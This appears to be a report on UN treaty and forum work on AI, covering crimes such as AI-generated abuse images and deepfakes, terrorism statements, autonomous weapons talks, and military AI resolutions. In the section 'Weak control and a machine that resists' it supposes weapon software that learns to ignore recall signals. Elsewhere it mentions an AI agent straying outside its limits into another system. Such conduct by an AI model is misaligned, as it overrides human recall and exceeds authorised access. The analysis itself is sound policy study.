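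The offence of making child sexual abuse material has rested largely on the fact that a real child suffered when someone made the picture, but an image generator can produce a picture of a child who does not exist. Generating such a picture falls under the same offence if the law also aims to stop a market that endangers other children, but not if its only purpose is to protect the child in the picture.

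The text that the United Nations (2024) circulated on 7 August defines child sexual abuse material broadly, but Article 14(3) lets a state limit the offence to material that represents an "existing person" or to material that shows abuse visually. A state that takes the first option can exclude material about wholly invented children but must still cover a generated image with a real child's face. A state that takes the second can exclude written stories while still covering every generated picture.

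Iran and the Democratic Republic of the Congo asked the committee to delete this paragraph, and lost by 51 votes to 94, with 10 abstentions. This was the closest of the four votes, and the nearest the negotiation came to a decision about AI. Russia, China, South Africa, Kenya and Malaysia voted for deletion. The United States, Japan, Brazil, the Philippines and the members of the European Union were among those that voted to keep it. Ecuador, which voted to delete it, told the committee that its law punishes all sexual exploitation of minors and that it would not apply the article restrictively, according to a transcript from Digital Watch.

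The vote settled how far the treaty covers generated images, whether or not delegates had them in mind, but those 51 votes should not be counted as votes about AI. The treaty paragraph applies equally to drawings, novels and comics, and the argument over whether to punish such works is much older than image generators. Governments that voted to keep it may have been thinking of free expression, and some that opposed it may have wanted wide powers over obscene material in general.

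The choice can also hinder investigations, because the convention lets a state refuse to help if the act is not a crime under its own law. If one country punishes images of invented children and its neighbour does not, police in the first may get no help obtaining server records from the second. Without those records, they may be unable to tell whether the child is invented.

For adults the gap is probably wider. Article 16 covers sharing an intimate image without the consent of the person shown, but its definition refers to a recording of something that "was private at the time of the recording". A sexual deepfake records nothing private, because the event never took place. A court could stretch the definition, which allows for recordings "made by any means", and states can pass stricter laws, but the article's ordinary meaning fits a leaked photograph, not a deepfake. *The final call* (Walker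 and Oliveira, 2024), a review for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, lists the provisions on abuse material and intimate images among the good parts of the treaty. NCMEC expects Articles 14 to 16 to improve the response to child exploitation if states enforce them. Both judgements may be right about photographs of real people even if the treaty doesn't cover deepfakes.

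Article 11, on the misuse of devices, covers people who make or sell programs "designed or adapted primarily" for breaking into systems or interfering with data. A language model that a criminal has altered and sells for writing malicious software could qualify. A general-purpose model would not, however often criminals use it, because crime is not its main purpose. The article covers only tools for the computer offences in Articles 7 to 10, so it does not apply to a program built to produce sexual images of classmates.

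The premise therefore holds for fraud and intrusion but fails where the offence is defined by how someone made the picture. This is a reason to repair two definitions, but hardly a reason to create a separate category of "AI crime". States could make the repairs through the supplementary protocol that the Assembly asked the committee to negotiate, which could add offences.

At the Global Mechanism in July 2026, INTERPOL, the international police organisation, said that rented malicious software was industrialising cybercrime, according to UNIDIR. If AI lets a small gang commit as much crime as a large one, the police may be unable to keep up even if every act is already illegal. A new offence would not help them, but more investigators and faster exchange of evidence might.

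### Terrorism and the words "new technologies"

AI has usually come up in the Security Council's terrorism debates as one item in a list. The Council had been discussing terrorists' use of technology for years before AI entered the debate. In December 2022, under India's presidency, it adopted a presidential statement, a text that all its members accept without a vote. ThePrint's *Under India's presidency, UNSC adopts statement underscoring obligation of nations* reports that this happened at a briefing on threats from terrorism. The Council welcomed the Delhi Declaration, in which its Counter-Terrorism Committee had addressed new and emerging technologies. The Council also asked for non-binding guiding principles.

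Two sets of principles followed on technologies that terrorists were visibly using. The United Arab Emirates chaired the committee when it produced the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles on drones, and the UAE Mission to the UN now wants states to turn existing guidance into practical capabilities. The Algeria Guiding Principles, which UN Press reported from a Council briefing in early 2025, deal with new financial technologies. Neither set is about AI. UN Press' *Security Council Adopts Presidential Statement* (2025) describes a further January 2025 statement, in which the Council stressed that force alone would not defeat terrorism and that states must address the conditions in which it spreads.

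By 2026 AI came up regularly in Security Council discussions of terrorism. In February speakers at a Council briefing on the Islamic State group, also called ISIL or Da'esh, cited "advanced artificial intelligence" alongside cryptocurrencies, cyber tools and drones, as UN Press (2026) reported. The Secretary-General reports on the group twice a year, and the 23rd report is dated 30 July, according to *Counter-Terrorism* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. When the Council discussed that report on 5 August, the American deputy ambassador Tammy Bruce took from it a list of technologies that terrorists increasingly use: satellite communications, AI, drones and cryptocurrencies. She said this growing use demanded vigilance from states and companies (Bruce, 2026, *Remarks At a UN Security Council Briefing On Threats to International Peace*).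 China said in August that terrorist organisations increasingly exploit the internet, AI and drones for "incitement, recruitment, financing and attacks", according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

These statements show that the United States and China both regard AI as a terrorist tool, but they give much less detail about how terrorists use it. China names four purposes and three technologies but does not say which technology serves which purpose, so a reader cannot tell whether AI helps with propaganda, planning an attack or both. Officials were more specific about drones. At the August briefing, a UN official described work with countries to keep drones out of the hands of non-state groups, UN Press reported.

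France called a further meeting for 11 September 2026, the 25th anniversary of al-Qaida's attacks on the United States. *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a UN News report carried by Global Issues, said the briefers were expected to focus on militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms for recruitment and planning. It also described "reportedly tense talks" on the presidential statement, over references to particular groups and new language on technology. UN News called the statement the Council's first on terrorism in five years, but the Council had also issued statements on terrorism in 2022 and 2025.

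Press accounts of the result differ on whether the Council named AI. *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports deep concern over the use of "new technologies" for terrorism, particular concern over the internet and other ICTs, and concern over drones that attack critical infrastructure or carry drugs and arms. It does not report any mention of AI. *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones*, an Indian news agency story on Prokerala, quotes a unanimous "press statement" that lists AI last, after drones, satellites and social media.

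Xinhua's report is probably closer to the agreed text. It correctly identifies the document as a presidential statement, and the phrases it reports are in the Council's usual style. In the Indian story's quotation, the Council is told what it "must" do, which sounds more like a speech. But Xinhua's report is a summary and could have left out a word. If it is complete, the Council agreed on a phrase much like the one the OEWG used in 2022, and added that technology also offers opportunities for counter-terrorism.

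Nobody has publicly reported which members objected to the language on technology, or which words they objected to. Doubt about the threat is an unlikely reason, since the United States and China had both named AI five weeks earlier. Some members may have feared that a Council text naming AI would set a precedent for wider action on it. Security Council Report (2026) found in March that the Council's engagement with ICTs and AI was "limited, fragmented, and politically contested". At the meeting, the Council's president, Jérôme Bonnafont of France, spoke in general terms, saying that terrorists use "our own innovations against us".

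### An offender, a police force and a victim

Treating AI as a crime problem assumes that there is an offender, that there is a victim, and that a state can and will pursue the offender. These assumptions hold for voice-cloning gangs and for most terrorism, where the Security Council has for 25 years required governments to prosecute the people responsible.

The convention's offences require intent, so they are weakest when nobody meant to do wrong. When an AI agent strays outside its limits and enters another system, this may look like illegal access, but the operators did not intend it and no court can try the software. The convention also provides for company liability, but only for taking part in one of its offences, so a company is not liable under it if no offence was committed. A prosecutor might argue that someone always chose to switch the agent on. States can punish that choice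 if it was reckless, but the treaty does not require them to. If the operators were only careless, the remedy is more likely to come from civil liability or safety regulation, neither of which the convention covers.

The treaty's reliance on national police leaves another gap, because cooperation depends on the state that holds the evidence wanting the offender caught. According to UNIDIR, several delegations at the Global Mechanism said that the lines between state operations, criminal groups and politically motivated hackers were blurring. A government that employs the hackers, or finds them useful, has little reason to hand over their records. The cyber forums have norms for that situation, but those norms carry no criminal penalties.

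A flood of AI-generated propaganda may reduce trust in an election without defrauding or defaming any one person. Governments could make producing such material a crime, but they could also easily use an offence that requires no identifiable victim against satirists and opposition parties. This is why disputes over human rights took up so much of the negotiation, and why states would have struggled to agree on a broad offence of harmful AI content even if a government had proposed one.

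## Autonomous weapons and the demand for human control

Governments that object to autonomous weapons worry about a machine deciding what to strike, even when soldiers follow their orders, the weapon works, and nobody has criminal intent. They raised this concern at the UN years before the cyber forums began to discuss AI. In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons commissioned the informal meetings that preceded the formal expert group of 2017, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

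### From guiding principles to a draft text

In November 2019 the parties adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles drafted by the group. They restate the group's 2017 conclusions on humanitarian law and state responsibility, and add that people must answer for decisions to use these weapons because a machine cannot be held accountable. Under the principles, states should also check the legality of new weapons and consider the risks of hacking and of terrorists acquiring the technology. Another principle is that the technology should not be described in human terms.

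The parties came closest to demanding human control in a principle on "human-machine interaction". Under the principle, this interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, but it should ensure compliance with international law. A government could therefore argue that careful design and testing are enough, even if nobody watches the weapon in flight.

Several governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of humanitarian law, wanted firmer rules and proposed a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC's 2021 version would ban weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand and predict, and weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, subject to limits on the kind of target, the area, the duration and the presence of civilians. France, Germany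 and several other European states proposed their own two-tier approach in 2022.

The structure attracted wide support, partly because governments could put very different weapons in the banned tier. *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* is a 2024 proposal from Australia, Canada, Estonia, Japan, the United States and others, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024). It also pairs prohibitions with "other regulatory measures", but on the basis of existing humanitarian law. It would prohibit weapons designed to attack civilians, which are already illegal. A munition that searches for armed soldiers would fall under the ICRC's ban but could be lawful under the draft articles if it can tell soldiers from civilians.

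The parties slowly moved the group's mandate towards drafting a text. In December 2021 they asked it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to GGE on LAWS (2022), a document of the expert group. ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.) In 2023 they asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding, according to CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025). Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired the group from 2024, collected the proposed elements in a "rolling text" and revised it after each round.

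In the 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), delegations provisionally stayed close to the common description of an autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. They added that no part of the text would have consensus until all of it did.

Because of the word "and", this description seems to exclude a drone whose pilot chooses a tank by video link and then loses the signal to jamming, leaving software to steer the drone through the last few hundred metres. The software engages the target, but a person identified and selected it. The description also does not mention AI, so an older munition that homes in on any radar signal it detects could qualify with no machine learning on board. The weapons talks are therefore an imperfect guide to what governments think about AI.

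### One munition under three formulas

Delegations have used three main phrases for the role people must play in the use of autonomous weapons, and one example shows how much the phrases differ. A commander has reports of enemy air-defence vehicles in a stretch of farmland ten kilometres across. She launches a loitering munition, which can circle for two hours, and gives it the area and one type of target, a tracked vehicle with a working radar. Forty minutes later the munition finds a match and dives. The commander knew only that a vehicle of that type was probably in the area.

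Campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. The ICRC was still asking for rules to preserve such control in November 2026, Jurist reported. States have never agreed on a definition. If it means that a person must approve each target, the commander did not have it, however empty the farmland was. On a looser reading, she must understand how the munition behaves, know the area well enough to foresee what it will hit, and be able to call it off. By that standard, she had meaningful control if the fields were clear of civilians and the radio link worked, but she would lose it if jamming cut the link or if the munition could circle for two days.

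The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which has been Pentagon policy since 2012. This standard emphasises the decision to launch. A commander who chose the place, time and type of target on reasonable information has exercised judgement, even if the link to the weapon breaks. But Pentagon rules require the weapon to keep to the time and area she intended, or else to stop or ask for further instructions.

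Critics object that the word "appropriate" lets the state using the weapon judge its own conduct. Defenders can reply that an artillery crew cannot recall a shell either, yet nobody calls a shell uncontrolled. The comparison is only partly fair, because the crew chooses where to aim, while the commander leaves the munition to find where to strike.

In 2025, most states in Geneva supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which combines both ideas. Under this standard, whether a launch is acceptable depends on the surroundings. The launch over farmland would probably be acceptable, and the same launch over open sea would be even easier to defend. Over a market town, the commander would need a smaller area, a shorter flight or a live video link. The group had already agreed on similar limits in its 2023 report, which covered the types of target and the duration,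 geographical scope and scale of an operation. The report set no figures, so the commander would still have to decide whether ten kilometres and two hours were too much.

The differences are clearest when something changes after launch. Suppose that half an hour into the flight, families fleeing a nearby battle start to cross the farmland. On the looser reading of meaningful control, the commander must be able to notice them and recall the munition. Under the American phrase, her judgement was sound unless she had reason to expect them. Under a context-appropriate standard, the question is whether the risk of such movement should have led her to choose a shorter flight. A government can therefore accept one phrase and reject another without contradicting itself. The third phrase is attractive partly because both camps can read their own view into it.

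### Weak control and a machine that resists

In each version of the story, the munition works as designed. The commander's control is weak because she drew the area too large or lost her link, and she or her superiors could have strengthened it by choosing differently. Testing and tighter limits can reduce even misidentifications, such as a strike on a farm vehicle with an unusual transmitter.

A system that resists control would be a different problem. The munition's software might learn in training that a recall signal stops it from completing its task, and then ignore the signal whenever a target is near. Shrinking the area would not solve this, because the limit works only if the software stays within it. Someone would have to find the behaviour before launch or build a cut-off that the software cannot override.

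The description in the rolling text covers both munitions without distinguishing between them. Of the major powers' proposals, China's came closest to the second problem. In 2018 it listed five characteristics of the weapons it thought the talks should cover: lethality, full autonomy, indiscriminate effects, the impossibility of ending an attack once it has begun, and "evolution", meaning that the weapon learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Evolution resembles loss of control, but an attack can be impossible to end just because the weapon's makers gave it no off switch. Governments raised the wider fear of losing control over general-purpose AI mainly in the Security Council, not in Geneva.

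### The First Committee's resolutions

Austria took the subject to the First Committee, where, unlike in Geneva, no single state can block a text. Human Rights Watch (2024) counts 42 states that co-sponsored Austria's first resolution, in 2023, which asked the Secretary-General to collect views and report on them. The 2024 resolution brought the debate to New York, and in 2025 the sponsors urged the Geneva group to finish the elements it was drafting.

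| Resolution | Committee vote (for, against, abstaining) | Assembly vote | What the Assembly asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164-5-8 | 152-4-11 | a report on the views of states and others |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161-3-13 | 166-3-15 | consultations in New York, open to all states |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156-5-8 | 164-6-7 | completed elements, with a view to future negotiations |

The General Assembly figures for 2024 and 2025 come from its official records, both titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024, 2025). Support stood at 163 states in autumn 2026, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups.

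Small changes in the number of votes in favour mean little. The 2023 resolution received 164 votes in favour in the committee and 152 in the Assembly less than two months later. Few governments are likely to have changed their minds about the same text in that time, so absences probably explain most of the gap. The same caution applies to the rise from 156 in the committee in 2025 to 163 in 2026.

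The sponsors of the 2025 text expressed concern about an emerging arms race, worse conflicts and humanitarian crises, miscalculation, a lower threshold for war, escalation, and the spread of the weapons to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Nearly all of these are things that governments or armed groups might do once they have the weapons. The sponsors did not say in that list that a machine should never choose whom to kill.

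States have raised that moral objection in general terms. In 2024 they spoke of "serious challenges and concerns" from "humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives", according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. Campaigners were more direct. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch described that year's vote as a sign of appetite for tackling the concerns that come with "removing human control from the use of force". The broader list probably helped the sponsors, because a government that sees nothing wrong in principle with machine targeting can still fear an arms race. For the same reason, the 163 votes cannot all be read as endorsements of the autonomy framing.

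### Where the main powers disagree, and who moved

Austria and its partners argue that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Those laws require anyone who plans or carries out an attack to call it off if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. In the farmland case, the commander is not watching, so she cannot learn that the target is not military. Supporters of a treaty conclude that the law needs a new rule about how much a commander must be able to see or foresee.

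Russia contends that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and in a 2024 working paper it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, Jurist reports. In the same case, the argument would be that the duty to take precautions already binds the commander at launch, and that she must not launch if she cannot foresee what the munition will hit. This reading of the law is coherent, but it has a practical weakness because each army would judge for itself how much foresight is enough, usually in secret.

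The United States has long argued that automation can make attacks more accurate and spare civilians, and it prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. It voted for the 2024 resolution and against the 2025 one, but its policy changed less than its vote, because the Biden administration had also declined to support a treaty. The switch still mattered in the committee, where the United States left the large majority and became one of five opponents, with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

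India's votes followed the opposite pattern. It voted against the 2023 resolution, along with Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, but did not vote against the committee's resolutions in the next two years. It had objected largely because it wanted the subject to stay in Geneva, where the main military powers take part and decide by consensus, and it also considered a binding instrument premature. Its softer votes did not bring it closer to a treaty. *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot*, published in the Austrian daily Heute in November 2026, still named India with the United States, Russia and Israel as the states blocking binding rules.

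Israel abstained on the 2023 resolution and voted against the 2025 one. Like the United States, it speaks of human judgement and sees military and humanitarian benefits in autonomy. China also abstained in 2023, and its reasoning has been more consistent than the others'. It accepts a ban in principle, but only on a narrow class of weapons. A munition would fall outside that class as long as its commander can recall it and its software does not keep learning. China can therefore support a ban that would not cover most of the autonomous weapons that armies now want.

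### The 2026 sessions and the review conference

The group's mandate was due to expire in 2026. In November 2025, several states submitted a paper to the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties that called the rolling text a "sufficient basis" for fulfilling the mandate. The meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, but it set the dates for two more sessions of the group and for the review conference.

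The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reports that at the first session, in March, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose within a week from over 40 to over 70. Much of the increase came when a group of African states joined the call. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the convention's 128 parties among the supporters, just over half.

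The chair opened the last session, which ran from 31 August to 4 September, by reminding delegates that their task was to agree on elements of an instrument, "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a UN transcript. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, the chair later told the conference's preparatory committee, according to another UN transcript. An agency story in Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), described the result as a definition accepted by nearly 130 countries and a first step towards treaty talks. Løvold, whose organisation campaigns for a treaty, calls the report heavily watered down and blames the United States and Russia. Both descriptions can be accurate, since states may agree on a definition while removing most of the obligations that would have gone with it.

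When the review conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support early in the week, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

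Løvold describes how the proposal's wording weakened. By Thursday evening its operative parts were all in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark disputed text. Delegates were also arguing over whether a protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". This was part of the old dispute about whether the law has a gap. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. The draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "including prohibitions and restrictions" at around two o'clock on Saturday morning, but neither remained by half past three.

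The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" has received less attention than the loss of "negotiate", but it may matter as much. The phrase named the two tiers. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message that week. Without those words, states may spend the next two years on a text that bans nothing.

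The parties replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate", a verb they had already used in the group's 2021 mandate. Under that mandate the group had to work on "possible measures", but it must now produce a single instrument. It will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will settle the instrument's legal status only afterwards.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Her concession referred to the deadline set by Guterres, who leaves office at the end of the year. In 2023 he and the president of the ICRC called on states to establish new, binding international rules by 2026,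 an appeal that Atlas of Wars quotes. The ABC News report describes 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, which is a much easier target, but states missed both. The UN and the ICRC had repeated their appeal in August, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

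Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, Jurist reports. Those states could negotiate elsewhere, through a vote in the General Assembly or at a conference of their own. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the same convention had failed to ban either. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed out of both treaties. The mine ban still made the weapon hard to defend politically, and some states outside the treaty also reduced their use of mines. Advocates of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons hope for the same effect. That would be harder to achieve because mines are easy to recognise, while a munition that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that does not.

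## AI in armed forces and in nuclear command

Most of the AI that armed forces use sorts information for people, who then decide what to do. Intelligence software searches satellite images, intercepted calls and drone footage for things an analyst might want to see. Targeting systems combine such findings and propose places or vehicles to strike. Decision-support systems recommend courses of action to a commander. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, gives the example of the Maven Smart System, which American forces used to help identify targets in Iran during the American and Israeli air strikes of February to April 2026.

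Software of this kind does not fit the common description of an autonomous weapon if a person approves each strike, and the expert group in Geneva has no clear mandate to discuss it. Since 2024 the General Assembly has dealt with it separately, under the heading "artificial intelligence in the military domain".

### How a warning becomes a crisis

A hypothetical case shows how the dangers diplomats name most often are connected. Two neighbouring states are in a border dispute, and each uses software to watch the other's army. One moves fuel trucks for a routine exercise. The other's software has learned that fuel trucks tend to move before an attack, and it reports that an attack is likely within hours. Because the system has been right for months, the duty officer passes the warning on without asking an analyst to check it. Her government puts its missile units on alert. The neighbour's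 software detects the alert and recommends striking the missiles before they can be launched.

Acting on the false warning is a miscalculation. The officer's failure to check it is over-trust, also called automation bias, which is the tendency to accept what a machine reports, especially under time pressure. The alert and the recommended strike are escalation, which happens faster because software on both sides reacts within minutes. Arms racing may explain why both states bought the systems and tested them so little, since neither wanted to be slower than the other.

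### The 2024 resolution and the Secretary-General's report

The Netherlands and South Korea brought the subject to the First Committee in 2024. The committee approved their draft by 165 votes to 2 (North Korea and Russia), with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The sponsors named much the same risks as those in the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, including an arms race, miscalculation and escalation.

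The UN General Assembly adopted the text, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), on 24 December 2024 as resolution 79/239. It began by affirming that international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law, applies to the matters it governs throughout the life cycle of military AI, and it stressed the importance of "responsible application". Both points caused trouble a year later. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons.

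António Guterres published the resulting report, his first on the subject, in June 2025. It combines his own summary and conclusions with submissions from individual governments. As with speeches, governments can make submissions without anyone else's agreement, even if they oppose the report itself. Russia had voted against commissioning the report but told the First Committee that it had made a substantial contribution setting out its position in detail. It then complained that the sponsors of the next resolution had ignored its view that states should first analyse how existing law applies.

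In 2025 the Netherlands and South Korea proposed a draft resolution for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, where states would discuss the observations and conclusions in the Secretary-General's report, existing and emerging proposals for rules, and next steps. The Dutch delegate called the exchanges the main new element of the draft, which by then had 63 co-sponsors, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

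The committee approved the draft, L.46, on 6 November 2025 by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/58, by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Support had hardly changed since 2024, but the United States had switched its vote from yes to no.

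### Why the United States changed its vote

The new text does not explain the American vote very well. In its spoken explanation, the United States rejected the references to international human rights law as not relevant to the topic, but a year earlier, in 2024, it had voted for an Assembly resolution whose opening paragraph affirmed that this law applies. The Geneva meeting was new, and the delegation could object to it separately.

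A change of policy fits the evidence better. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the vote to President Trump's call for the United States to win a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence", and to technology companies' claims that even mild international controls threaten their work. The United States' *Explanation of vote* supports the first link, as it begins with the administration's general position on the UN before turning to the resolution.

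The argument has five steps:

1. The Trump administration will reject any attempt by the UN to assert control over AI.
2. The resolution "risks starting down" a path towards a global governance regime.
3. The purpose of such a regime would be central control over a critical technology and over American "warfighters".
4. Deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.
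5. The United States is already the "gold standard" for the use of AI, including by armed forces, and is willing to discuss the subject outside the UN.

The refusal to accept UN control is a statement of policy. It is an argument against this resolution only if the resolution leads towards such control, so the objection depends mostly on the claim that it does. The Assembly's decision was modest. It arranged six three-hour sessions, open to all states and to the ICRC, academics, campaigners and companies, and asked UNODA for a factual summary. UN officials estimated the extra cost at about $77,600.

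The US claim that the talks might lead to rules is reasonable, although the delegation offered no evidence of how likely this was. International regimes often start with harmless meetings. The talks on autonomous weapons began that way in 2014, and many participating governments now want a treaty. The sponsors did not rule out a similar development. The Netherlands said that it did "not presume a fixed endpoint", and South Korea said that states should unite to establish principles for responsible use.

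The claim about central control is much harder to defend. First Committee resolutions are not binding, a treaty would bind the United States only if it joined, and the United States can veto any Security Council decision. The UN therefore cannot take command of American forces without American consent. A weaker version of the claim is more plausible, namely that repeated resolutions could make some uses of AI politically damaging, influence allies who fight alongside American units and, over many years, help to shape customary international law. But the United States would still make the final decision, so this pressure would not be the violation of sovereignty that the delegation described.

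Whether rules on military AI would slow innovation depends on the rules. Many companies sell the same AI models to armies and civilian customers, so a badly drafted military rule could slow civilian work as well. The delegation did not name a rule that would do this.

The United States claims to be the gold standard because its military was the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and the first to adopt ethical principles for AI. Even if American practice is the best in the world, that does not mean talks would do harm. It could equally be a reason to attend, because other governments might adopt the American rules as their model. Mexico voted for the resolution but worried about roughly this outcome. It complained of a clear asymmetry between the countries that already use military AI and those that do not, and said the sponsors had decided in advance what "responsible" meant.

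In the same speech, the United States said it was pleased to join the consensus on a cyber resolution that brought the Global Mechanism into operation. UN officials estimated that this permanent body would need nearly a million dollars of extra resources in 2026, so cost alone cannot explain why the United States accepted it and rejected three days of talks on AI. The voting rules may partly explain this, since the United States can block any text in the Global Mechanism but not in the First Committee. The delegation did not mention this difference.

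The United States described UN control of the technology as the danger. It did not say that military AI is safe or that other governments had exaggerated the risks, so its vote is poor evidence that it had changed its mind about miscalculation or escalation.

The Netherlands and South Korea spoke before the vote and the United States after it, so the first two could not answer the American case directly, though they seemed to expect objections. The Dutch delegate stressed that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out national approaches, and proposed a gradual process that would respect both. South Korea cited the Security Council debate it had organised that September, with around 80 participants, as proof of wide interest, and said that the First Committee had an important role to play.

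### Russia's objections, and those of states that voted yes

Russia voted no in both years, for reasons that partly contradict the American ones. The United States wanted to discuss military AI outside the UN, whereas Russia complained that the sponsors were promoting meetings outside the UN. Its main objection was to the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. Russia said these summits were not inclusive and the UN Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost.

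Russia objected mainly to the word "responsible". It said the sponsors wanted to impose an exclusively Western approach, in which AI must be human-centred, reliable and trustworthy. These criteria do not appear in humanitarian law and lack consensus. Russia also objected to the references to human rights law, the role given to non-governmental organisations and the vague arrangements for the Geneva meeting. It feared the meeting would repeat the New York consultations on autonomous weapons, where a limited number of states had restated familiar positions.

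Unlike the United States, Russia disputed the threat itself, calling it unacceptable to exaggerate the risks and saying that AI in weapons can reduce errors and miscalculation. In the border case, for example, better software might have recognised the exercise and prevented the alert. But an army can learn how often its software mistakes an exercise for an attack only by comparing the software's reports with what really happened, and real attacks are rare. Neither Russia nor the governments that fear AI will increase errors gave any figures.

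The separate votes on individual paragraphs suggest that few governments shared Russia's view of the risks. Russia had criticised four passages for dwelling on the risks. One of these, the sixth paragraph of the preamble, received 150 votes in the committee with 8 abstentions and no votes against, even from Russia or the United States, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The references to human rights law in the second paragraph and the first operative paragraph met more opposition, with 11 and 12 abstentions and one vote against each. India supported the resolution as a whole but abstained on both because it holds that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that human rights law is not a matter for this committee.

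Other supporters thought the text too weak. Egypt said that the sponsors should not put the opportunities of military AI on the same level as its serious risks, or refer to human control in a "thinned out manner" where human lives are at stake. Mexico regretted the resistance to clear language on significant human control. It also said that technological change should serve human development and not make "the military machinery more efficient". Mexico thus objects to the efficiency that Russia presents as the benefit of military AI, and its objection does not depend on the software making mistakes.

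Iran abstained. It thought it was premature to say that existing law fully applies to AI, and wanted a comprehensive study first. Belarus also abstained, and objected that the text does not define its main concepts.

### Three days in Geneva

The exchanges took place on 15-17 June 2026, and Klare describes them as the first gathering on the military use of AI under UN auspices. The United States did not attend, but governments and academics discussed the AI targeting system it had used against Iran.

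Many participants said that AI speeds up decisions in combat, which leaves less time for informed human judgement and makes errors and malfunctions more dangerous. They feared unintended escalation, unnecessary civilian deaths and breaches of humanitarian law. They worried about speed even when the software is accurate. An officer with two minutes to approve a target can do little more than trust the machine, so requiring human approval offers little protection.

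The proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful, but they did not agree on any of the proposals, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked governments to use the following months to prepare possible next steps for the General Assembly.

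According to UNODA's page for the meeting, the mandate provides only for a factual summary for the First Committee's autumn 2026 session, so the process continues only if states vote for it again. The committee also supported a resolution on autonomous weapons at that session, but that resolution has its own sponsors and forum.

### Mexico's resolution on nuclear command

Armed forces manage nuclear weapons through systems known as nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Satellites and radars detect a possible attack, officers assess the warning, a leader consults advisers and decides how to respond, and communication networks carry the order to the missile crews. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so all of this may have to happen within minutes. AI could help at several points, for example by combining data from different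 sensors, suggesting options to the leader or finding a working channel when others fail.

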